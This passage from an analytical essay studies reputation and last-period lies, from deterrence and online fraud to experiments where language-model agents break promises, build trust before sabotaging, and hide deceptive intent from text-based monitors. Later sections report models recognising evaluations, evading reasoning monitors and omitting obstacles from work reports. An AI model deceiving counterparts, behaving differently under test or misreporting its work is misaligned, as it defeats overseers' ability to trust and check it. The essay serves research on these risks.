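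Later work on reputation deals mostly with resolve. Researchers once doubted that past conduct mattered much, partly because they studied crises already under way. More recent evidence shows that a country's past actions are strongly related to its chance of facing a new dispute. The effect appears mainly when the new dispute is connected to the earlier one, so a government's conduct over a fishing zone may be a poor guide to what it would do over an ally. In a survey experiment, *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* finds that both states and leaders can acquire reputations. It also finds that beliefs about beliefs matter. If one government thinks its opponent has become more resolved, its own resolve may weaken, which may strengthen the opponent's further.

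A government can also learn from an adversary's statements when the adversary risks little by making them. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) describes how Russia learned from Germany's private statements of its position, although they were too noncommittal for anyone to catch Germany in a bluff and no domestic audience heard them. Successful diplomacy is therefore not enough to show that a record of honesty made the statements credible.

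A researcher who counts successful and failed threats only in crises can wrongly conclude that a good record makes threats less effective. Suppose that 80 of a country's 100 potential challengers would back down if they believed its threats, and the other 20 would fight anyway. If the country has an excellent record, the 80 never start a crisis, so it threatens only the other 20, and every threat fails. A country with a poor record faces all 100, and if 40 of them back down during the crisis, its threats succeed 40 per cent of the time.

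In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) uses this reasoning to explain a dispute over real data. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, critics of deterrence theory, removed cases with less credible threats from Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's data set. Deterrence failed more often in the cases that remained. Fearon argues that this apparent evidence against the theory is what one should expect if states consider the credibility of threats before they start a crisis.

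### Sellers about to leave

Online markets record thousands of sellers in a common format, so researchers who study them depend less on memorable cases. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu tracked eBay sellers of goods such as laptops and collectible coins. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first but did much less damage.

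Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The theory predicts this, because a seller with little future trade left to protect may send worse goods or stop answering complaints. But the bad ratings could instead have led to the exit. A seller who is ill, short of money or losing interest may provide bad service without planning to, and then give up because of the complaints. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations, and neither implies that the seller had been honest for years in order to cheat at the end.

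Sellers' intentions are sometimes clearer on hidden online drug markets. The marketplace usually holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, but well-rated sellers may ask buyers to release the money early. In an exit scam, a seller collects as many of these early payments as possible and disappears without sending the goods. In 2012, Tony76, a highly rated seller on Silk Road, announced a sale, asked for early payment and vanished. Marketplace operators can do the same on a larger scale. In 2015, the operators of Evolution, then the leading market, closed it and took an estimated $12 million in bitcoin that they were holding for buyers and sellers.

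A scam like this doesn't require years of planning. Suppose a seller makes $2,000 a week from honest trade and could gain an extra $20,000 by disappearing now. If the only reason to discount the future is a 5 per cent weekly chance of arrest, future trade is worth $38,000 and the seller stays. If a police operation raises that chance to 10 per cent, future trade is worth $18,000 and the seller leaves with the money, though they may not have considered cheating a week earlier. Buyers may mistake an arrest for a scam, since either way the seller stops replying and the parcels don't arrive.

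These betrayals make up a small part of the trade. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2019), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, analyse more than 1.5 million sales and find that only a small share received bad ratings. Sellers who got bad ratings lost sales and were more likely to leave. The collapse of Evolution did not drive buyers or sellers away from online drug markets, and other sites soon replaced it. Most sellers with good records were evidently delivering most of the time. These findings are weaker evidence of how they would behave if one order were worth more than all their future trade.

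### Manipulators who were caught

Stock manipulation offers larger gains from a single lie. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, identify 142 cases from US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases between 1990 and 2001. Most involved small, thinly traded stocks. The likely manipulators were people who could plausibly know something about the company, such as its managers, large shareholders and brokers. Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards.

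Aggarwal and Wu's explanation resembles Sobel's model of a friend and an enemy. An insider who buys shares may know they are worth more than their price, or may only want others to think so. Investors can't tell which, so they buy too and push up the price, and the manipulator sells to them. In the model, manipulation can become more profitable when more investors are looking for information, because they compete for the same shares.

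But the investors in this account trust the insider because of his position, and the cases don't show that manipulators had first built a record of honest trades. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, manipulated stocks eleven times and made $800,000 by posting messages on Yahoo Finance boards. His success is hard to attribute to a long record of accurate advice. Some lies succeed because the receiver is careless or hopes they are true.

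A professional analyst has more of a reputation to exploit. Crawford recounts the SEC's case against Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Blodget publicly kept a favourable rating on the company LifeMinders while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but he described the stock with contempt in an email to colleagues. He was later banned from the industry for life and fined millions of dollars. Without the emails, investors would have had only a series of poor forecasts as evidence that he was dishonest rather than too optimistic.

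Aggarwal and Wu note that their sample includes only manipulators the SEC acted against, so it may overrepresent unskilled ones. The number of known cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. In 2003, the SEC's budget rose by 70 per cent and it brought 30 per cent more administrative proceedings of all kinds. Aggarwal and Wu found that manipulators sell at higher prices in busier and more volatile stocks. They argue that the missing cases don't undermine this finding, because manipulators should escape notice more easily in such stocks. Their argument supports a comparison among known manipulators, but it doesn't help an investor estimate what share of trusted insiders are manipulators.

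Publicity distorts that share in the other direction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trusted senders lie at a decisive moment. If writers describe half of the betrayals but only 1 per cent of the honest cases, readers will encounter about 25 betrayals and 9 or 10 honest senders. Betrayals will make up 72 per cent of the published cases, although the true rate is 5 per cent. Undiscovered lies lower the published share by an amount that nobody can measure.

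Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute a popular account of the Second World War, in which the British deliberately let German bombers destroy Coventry without warning to protect the secret that they had broken German codes. If true, the story would be a clear example of saving an asset for a higher stake.

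## Experiments with AI agents that make and break announcements

Histories of spies and fraudsters overrepresent betrayals and rarely record what the liar had planned. Experiments with AI agents partly avoid both problems. These agents are programs that read a description of a game and return messages and moves. Researchers can log every announcement, kept or broken, and ask each agent to write down its intentions first.

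### Agents that learned when to break agreements

In an early example from the AI company DeepMind, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár and colleagues, 2022) described agents built for a game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and all move at once. The agents couldn't chat, but two of them could agree to limit their moves in the coming turn. Agents that always kept such agreements beat agents that couldn't negotiate, but did worse than agents that made agreements and then broke them.

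The researchers tried two defences: an honest agent could refuse to negotiate with a player that had broken an agreement, or it could punish that player by trying to weaken it for the rest of the game. Punishment removed more of the cheats' advantage. They then trained another agent to choose when to break its agreements with the punishers. It learned to do so only when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little to retaliate, mostly late in the game. It kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements and still did slightly better than the punishers.

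An opponent who judged this agent by its average behaviour would have been almost certain that it would keep the next agreement, even in the few positions where it would not. The defence also worked only because the researchers had built the honest agents to punish. Punishing takes moves that a player could use to win, so agents free to choose would be tempted to stop, much like the receivers in Kivinen and Kuzmics's model.

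These agents could play only Diplomacy. More recent experiments use large language models, general-purpose systems trained mainly on text, which can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and write their own messages.

### Plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five such agents play the same game for ten rounds to find out whether they plan their lies. At the start of each round, every agent writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will announce. The agents then announce their actions in turn, each after reading the earlier announcements, and finally choose their actions privately. Afterwards they see what everyone announced and did. Each agent then rates its trust in every other agent from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through), and sees the scores it gave when it plans the next round.

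The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Shi and colleagues tested 126 combinations of game and group. In 18 of them, all five agents used the same model, and in the other 108, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of about 126,000 decisions. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in the same-model groups.

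| Game | What each player chooses | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer or leave it to someone else | 29% | 62% | 66% |
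| Public Goods | How many of five tokens to put in a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link and broke every one in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma. The payoffs probably explain much of the contrast. In Weakest Link, each player earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If the others choose 5, a player who announced 5 earns 5 by keeping to it and less by making less effort. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish earns a player 3.8 more than ordering the cheap one, whatever the others order. Claude could not have gained by breaking any of its Weakest Link announcements, so an observer who had seen only those games would have little evidence of whether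 it keeps its announcements when breaking them is profitable.

When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned to do so in private. This was true of about 79 per cent of broken announcements across the same-model groups, and of at least 98 per cent for every model in the Diner's Dilemma. But for GPT it was true of only 32 per cent in El Farol and under 5 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In both games the best action depends on what the others do, so an agent may plan honestly and then change its mind. In El Farol, for example, an agent that has announced it will go to the bar has a good reason to stay at home if two others then announce that they are going. The other agents can't see the plan, so they can't tell a change of mind from a planned lie.

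Shi and colleagues found four patterns in how often groups of agents broke their announcements over the ten rounds. Some groups broke almost all of them throughout, such as GPT in the Diner's Dilemma, whose rate never fell below 90 per cent. Others soon became more honest. Claude's rate in the same game fell from 100 per cent to 6 per cent in the second round and then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent, while GPT's rate in Public Goods fell from 97 per cent to 5 per cent by the tenth. Other rates fell more slowly, with Claude's going from 95 to 41 per cent in the Tragedy of the Commons and Llama's from 72 to 10 per cent in Weakest Link. Only GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma became clearly less honest, as its rate rose from 10 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

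Greater honesty did not always lead to cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents earned about 2 a round throughout, the payoff when everybody orders the expensive dish. They kept ordering it but mostly stopped promising not to. In Public Goods, Claude's payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies that average contributions rose from zero to about two tokens out of five. GPT became just as honest in that game while contributing almost nothing.

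These agents didn't behave like Sobel's enemy, but they had little reason to in this experiment. All rounds had the same stake, and the printed prompts don't state the number of rounds, so the agents had no obvious round to save a lie for. In 13 of the 18 same-model groups, agents broke more announcements in the first round than in the tenth. They seem to have started by bluffing and stopped when it no longer worked.

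GPT's agents also missed an arrangement that patient players could have sustained. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3. A diner who switches to the expensive dish earns 6.8 once, but if everybody then orders expensive dishes, each earns 2 from then on. The diner who switches therefore gains 3.8 now and loses 1 in every later round, so a diner who expects at least four more rounds should keep ordering the cheap dish. GPT's agents instead each earned 2 in every one of the ten rounds, but they didn't know how long the game would last, so they may have had little reason to count on later rounds.

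### False announcements that help the listener

Llama's agents broke about as many announcements in the Diner's Dilemma as GPT's did, yet they earned 2.99 a round. GPT's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama's did the opposite. If a Llama agent had ordered the expensive dish as announced, it would have reduced each other diner's payoff by 1.20. The number of broken announcements therefore measures how often words and actions differ, but not who gains from the difference.

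A listener who noticed the pattern could have predicted Llama's orders almost perfectly by expecting the opposite of what it announced. Even so, Llama's agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, slightly below the 1.17 that GPT's agents gave each other. When Claude and GPT played together, their scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4 as both began to announce the expensive dish openly, although nobody's payoff improved. An agent could earn a high trust score by honestly announcing that it would act against the others' interests.

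### Models that may read announcements differently

Llama fared much worse when it was outnumbered. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62. When Llama announced last, after reading the others' announcements, its payoffs fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT had almost no payoff gap, because both models ordered the expensive dish.

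Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when they announce it. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish whatever anyone says.

The payoffs don't establish that Llama follows announcements. Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where everybody announced the expensive one, so Llama may simply favour the cheap dish. Shi and colleagues measured how often an agent's action matched the other side's announcements. When a lone Llama announced first among Claude agents, the rate was 55 per cent for Llama and 80 per cent for Claude, which is not what one would expect if Llama were the model that follows announcements. When two Llamas played with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned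 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by showing Llama random announcements and checking whether its orders change.

A large gap in payoffs can arise without exploitation. In El Farol, one Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced first earned 7.40 a round, while the Llama agents earned 0.04. The Llama agents usually announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so Claude could go to an empty bar without reducing their payoffs.

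### Memory from one game to the next

The trust scores in that experiment lasted only ten rounds. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let agents carry memories from one game of Avalon to the next. In Avalon, some players are secretly evil. In the five-player version, the group chooses teams for up to five missions, and either of the two evil players can secretly sabotage a mission they are on. The evil players win if three missions fail, or if they correctly guess which good player knew their identities. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another to use in the next one.

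In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. Ellawela counted favourable words such as "reliable" for each agent in the notes from the first 20 games. In the other 30, the two agents with the highest counts received 46 per cent more places on mission teams than the two with the lowest. The difference was 38 per cent without the places that agents gave themselves.

It is less clear that the favoured agents deserved this trust. Roles were assigned at random in each game, so an agent's loyalty in one game was no evidence of its loyalty in the next. The five agents were also copies of one model, with different names and memories. An agent that by luck drew good roles more often early on might have collected more favourable notes. In game 35, one agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role.

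The record could still have been useful if an agent's manner changed with its role, because players could watch for the change. The notes described one agent, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been good and never after games in which he had been evil. But the agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, so hindsight may have shaped them.

Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to win trust, then sabotaged later ones. This resembles Ettinger and Jehiel's deceptive tactic, though here the players deceive through their actions as well as their words. The tactic was more common when the model was set to reason more before answering. It appeared in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, it appeared in none of the 6 games in the same comparison and in 27 of 76 games elsewhere in the study. Twelve games are too few to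 measure the effect precisely, and the tactic was slightly more common at medium effort than at high. Evil players may also have let the first mission succeed out of caution, because its team has two players and sabotage would immediately expose them to a good partner.

While the Avalon agents formed their own opinions of one another, some agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) received a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses. Each turn, an agent announces whom, if anyone, it will attack next turn.

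The agents' announcements proved false 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with explicit permission. These figures include honest changes of mind, as when an agent names one target and then finds that another neighbour has become weaker. In almost all the false announcements, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. No more than about 2 per cent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

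Showing agents the records left the overall rate of false announcements almost unchanged, but it made attacks after a promise of peace even rarer. An empty threat gives its target little reason to retaliate, while a broken promise of peace gives it a strong reason. Reputation thus changed which lies agents told more than how many they told, as it had for the human managers in Tergiman and Villeval's card experiment. The records also seem to have helped the group. Agents without permission to lie preserved 54 per cent of the biosphere when they could see the records and 40 per cent when they couldn't. Agents with permission to lie preserved 61 per cent with the records and 46 per cent without them.

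### Private plans as evidence of intent

Permission to lie is one of several features of a prompt that can affect how honest an agent looks. In their planning prompt, Shi and colleagues ask the agent separately what it will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ. They also tell it to make a strategic decision that maximises its outcome. Agents asked to keep their word might have deviated from their announcements much less often. Shi and colleagues call the planned deviations "self-reported" because the text of a plan may not reflect the computation that later produces the action.

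Their companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), uses one-round games and assigns each announcement to the model instead of letting the model write it. This isolates the decision to break a promise but leaves out the decision to make a false one.

An agent may also lie without mentioning it in its private reasoning. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Google's Gemma 3 hidden instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long the game would last. Each action had a one in ten chance of being reversed, so a defection could be an accident. The deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, the neutral agents 1 per cent and the benevolent agents none.

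The 84 per cent mostly shows that the deceptive agents followed their instructions. A classifier given only the text of the agents' reasoning could not tell the promises they meant to break from the ones they meant to keep. Another classifier, given the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, separated them perfectly. However, agents intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds compared. The researchers also recorded the activations when the agent stated its action. The model had evidently chosen an action by then, but it may not have planned the lie when it sent the message.

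These two experiments give different reasons for caution. A plan to deceive may partly be a response to how the researchers asked for it, and private reasoning without such a plan is poor evidence that an agent is honest.

Whether messages helped the deceptive agents depended on what the others could withhold from them. In the two-player game, messages let honest agents explain accidents and resume cooperation. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. In a four-player game, all the agents shared the benefit of each other's work. The others could not exclude a deceptive agent, so losing their trust did it little harm. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 a round with messages and 3.76 without.

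### Deadlines and larger stakes

The nuclear crisis simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to giving agents a decisive period. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival national leaders in 21 games. Each turn, a leader publicly signaled an action and privately chose one, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

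Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level actions went further than it had signalled. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it at high ones, as Sobel's enemy does. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Payne groups the turns by the action Claude took. Even if an agent's actions strayed from its signals at random, its most extreme actions would tend to go further than it had signalled. Grouping the turns by signal would give a fairer test.

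GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four without one. In Payne's main example, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn. On the turn before the attack, it had signalled escalation and held back, so it hadn't built a record of honesty. Its opponent, Gemini, cited such gaps between words and actions when it predicted restraint again. On the last turn, GPT-5.2's chosen action matched its signal, though a rule that simulates accidents then raised the attack to all-out war. Gemini had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2's threats, as American officials may have learned to dismiss China's before the Korean War.

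The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The leaders' assigned personalities may also have affected the results, and with only 21 games, chance could have had a large effect too.

No model made even a minor concession in any of the games, and opponents became less aggressive after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. A false claim to be committed to an action would probably rarely work on such opponents.

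### Claims to be bound

In other studies, agents can make binding commitments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate agreements about their future actions, and a program or an AI judge enforces the terms. If one player has agreed to pay another, the system transfers the amount. Both players can see that the agreement is binding, so it resembles Schelling's enforceable bet more than the grain merchant's private agreement.

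Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, including 379 built on the game of chicken. Some versions add a message that cites a strong record of kept commitments, and others add a binding legal contract. Each scenario lasts one round, so the model cannot check the record, and the claim to have one is itself cheap talk.

A language model can also make a false commitment without any strategic purpose. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their software gives them no means to do. For example, an agent might promise a reminder it cannot send. An agent might similarly announce that it had locked in a decision when it had no tool for doing so. The receiver would be just as wrong to give way, even though the agent had gained nothing from earlier honesty and had no plan to exploit it.

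The table compares the experiments on the features that matter most for a trusted sender's last claim.

| Experiment | Record that agents can see | Do stakes vary? | Known final or decisive period? | Claim to be bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Ten rounds | No | No | No |
| Ellawela | Up to 50 games | Later missions can decide the game | At most five missions a game | No |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Summary of truthfulness, in some runs | Yes | No single decisive turn | No |
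| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 30 rounds | No | No | No |
| Payne | Earlier turns, with older ones fading | Yes | Yes, in 12 of 21 games | Not tested separately |
| Cobben and colleagues | Only a claimed record | Not within a game | Only one round | Real contracts, not unverified claims |

None of these experiments gives a sender a long record of checked reports and then has it claim to be bound when the stake is known to be much larger. Sobel's main prediction about decisive periods therefore remains largely untested for language models, and the predictions about binding claims have been tested even less. Developers have also released stronger models than any of those tested. If more reasoning makes early cooperation followed by sabotage more common, as it seemed to in Avalon, results from older models could understate how common this pattern is in newer ones.

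An experimenter could fill the gap with a tool that actually removes one of the sender's options but is available only in some games. The sender would make 50 reports that the receiver could check, then claim in a much larger final round to have used the tool. Only some receivers would be told in advance which round was the large one. The experimenter would know which claims were true, even when the receiver gave way. Such long records would not be expensive to produce, since Shi and colleagues put the cost of their 126,000 decisions at about $1,700.

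## What an AI agent's record attaches to

The miller knows who made the fifty-two moisture reports, because the same merchant came to the mill every week. Sobel's model also assumes a single sender who remains either a friend or an enemy throughout the relationship. An AI agent may have taken its name yesterday, and many other agents may be running the same underlying model under different names. Its operator may also have changed the model or its instructions since the last report.

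### Names that cost nothing

An AI agent that lies can escape its bad reputation by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem for people on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random in every period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can drop a name and return under a new one for free. A fixed share of players leaves each period, and the same number of newcomers replaces them.

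If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous period, and almost nobody would cheat. When new names are free, a player can cheat, gain the extra payoff of 1, and return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, but then one typing error or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

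A sturdier arrangement imposes dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established players and are often cheated in return. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time under Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer then earns slightly less than nothing in the first period, while an established player earns about 1.06. This gap is just large enough to stop an established player from cheating and changing names. Over an average stay of ten periods, the dues reduce each player's total payoff by about 0.53 out of a possible 10.

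Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers must always do worse than established players, because otherwise players could gain by changing names. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer payoffs from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on small stakes would waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

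The same reasoning applies to announcements. The builder in the earlier example had a discount factor of 0.9 and lost future trust worth 3 by lying. If the mayors immediately trusted any new name, the builder could return under one and lose nothing by lying. To deter a lie that gains 1, the mayors would have to ignore announcements from every new name for its first four projects, and to deter a lie that gains 2, for its first eleven. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long to be trusted.

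Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Other members can confirm that the person has only one such identifier but can't find out who the person is.

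This solution is harder to apply to AI agents, because one operator can start thousands of them. A limit of one name per agent would achieve little, so the limit would have to apply to the person or company responsible for the agents.

The agent identifiers that developers proposed in 2025 mostly verify who controls a key or a registered name. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card with its name, skills and address, and the publisher can sign the card. The signature shows who controls the key and that nobody has altered the card. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain, adds a registry of clients' feedback and another for checks by third parties, who might rerun the agent's work. A registered name makes it easier to find an agent's past clients, but it doesn't show that the operator has no other names, or that the clients were real and independent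 of the operator.

An accurate record can still mislead if an operator can discard the names of agents that did badly. Suppose an operator starts 1,000 agents, and each announces the results of five coin tosses without having seen them. About 31 agents will get all five right by luck. The operator can then discard the rest and present these agents as reliable informants. A receiver who sees only the record of one of these agents can't detect this, even if the registry checked every announcement carefully.

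### One lie, many copies

Different names can also belong to the same sender for the receiver's purposes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards. A lie by one would therefore be evidence about the other, though weaker evidence if the safeguards or instructions had influenced the lie. Developers already draw such inferences across models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

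If receivers punish every copy of a model for one copy's lie, a lie loses more future trust. Suppose ten instances of one model advise ten cities, and each city's future trust is worth 3. One instance could gain 20 by recommending a bad project. That gain exceeds the loss of 3 if only its own city would stop listening, but not the loss of 30 if all ten would.

The same applies to a false claim to be bound. If a successful claim gains 20, raising the loss from 3 to 30 means that the receiver must resist 40 per cent of the time, rather than 87 per cent, to deter the claim. A receiver who knows that the copies share a reputation can therefore give way more often and still deter false claims.

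But this deterrent works only if the decision-maker counts the losses in the other nine cities. An operator who earns money from all ten instances would count them. An instance that pursues only its own task would still compare a gain of 20 with a loss of 3. To resist the lie, it would have to value trust in each of the other cities at least 63 per cent as much as trust in its own.

A shared reputation can even make such an instance less honest. If each of the other nine instances has a 5 per cent chance of being caught in a lie in any period, the chance that none is caught is about 63 per cent. This lowers the instance's effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.57, because another instance's lie may soon end its own city's trust in it. Future trust is then worth only 0.44 to the instance, so it would lie for a gain of 1, which it would have refused with a separate reputation.

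Even an operator who counts every loss may not be deterred from lying. If all ten copies had a chance to gain 20 in the same week, they could lie before any city discovered the truth. Together they would gain 200 and lose 30. Receivers who rely on a shared reputation therefore need to know whether the copies' decisive periods coincide, as they might if all the copies were trading in one market on the day of a crash.

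Copies of a model also provide little independent evidence about one another. If three instances confirm that a fourth is bound, the receiver is in much the same position as the Germans who compared reports from several agents under MI5's control.

### A new sender behind an old name

An AI agent can keep its name after the disposition that earned its record has changed. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studies a sender like this, a government whose type can change without outsiders noticing. A trustworthy government always taxes output at a fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can charge the same rate or confiscate everything. Households decide each period whether to produce, and they lose their production costs if the government confiscates. At the start of each period, there is a small chance that a government of the other type has replaced the previous one.

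If a government's type never changed, a patient opportunist would imitate a trustworthy government forever. When types can change, trust can return after a confiscation, so an opportunist loses less by confiscating.

Phelan proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the households' current belief about the government. The table shows an example in which each type of government has a 5 per cent chance per period of being replaced by the other, the normal tax takes half of output, and the discount factor is 0.95. Households are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is no more than 50 per cent.

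| Periods without confiscation since the last one | Probability that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates | Overall chance of confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 92% | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| 4 or more | 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Trust returns gradually, and an opportunistic government confiscates unpredictably until all households produce. It then confiscates for certain, because waiting can't increase their trust further. A government that has confiscated recently is the most likely to confiscate again, but even one that confiscated in the last period may now be trustworthy.

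The last row matters most for long records. Households that have seen four good periods are as confident as households that have seen four hundred. An opportunist would have confiscated in the fourth period, so a government that didn't must have been trustworthy then, and only a change since then could have made it dangerous. In this example, the 5 per cent chance of an unseen change limits households' trust, however long the good record is.

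The result depends on households acting only on their current belief. Phelan shows that other equilibria can exist, including one in which households refuse to produce for some time after a confiscation and opportunists then behave well. The model also leaves out changes in the stakes. Phelan conjectures that if households could see when a government needed money urgently, their trust would fall before any betrayal.

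Developers usually announce new versions of the models behind AI agents, so a receiver who knows the date of an update can give earlier reports less weight, but the size of the change is harder to judge. OpenAI published its documentation for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. As Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card found that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A client who had relied on GPT-6 Astra's progress reports would therefore have had to check either new model's reports more closely.

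Other changes leave no public trace. An operator can give an agent new instructions between messages without changing its version number, so a receiver who watches only for updates will miss the change. The experiments with hidden prompts in the previous section show how much instructions can matter.

A name can also change hands, as in ERC-8004, where the identifier is a token that its owner can transfer. Friedman and Resnick mention two models by the economist Steven Tadelis in which firms sell their names. In one, names pass from more skilled owners to less skilled ones, which makes a good name weaker evidence of skill but not worthless. In the other, the prospect of selling gives an owner a reason to behave well to the end, because a damaged name would sell for less. So a market in names can discourage the seller from telling a last lie, but it also lets a buyer acquire a clean record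 without earning it. Someone planning one profitable lie might pay more for such a record than an honest buyer would.

### Records earned in tests

Much of the evidence about a new AI model comes from tests its developer runs before release. If the AI can tell these tests from real use, the tests resemble the low-stakes periods in Sobel's model, when even an enemy has reason to tell the truth.

Models have shown signs of recognising tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. A year later, the newsletter Transformer noted that GPT-6 Astra expressed much more awareness of evaluation in its written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the trade publication Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's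 samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a count based on that reasoning may miss some cases.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note acknowledging that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI advises readers to interpret that absence alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

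Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal states as well as in its words. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores how strongly the readings link awareness of a test to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold for such a link, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models.

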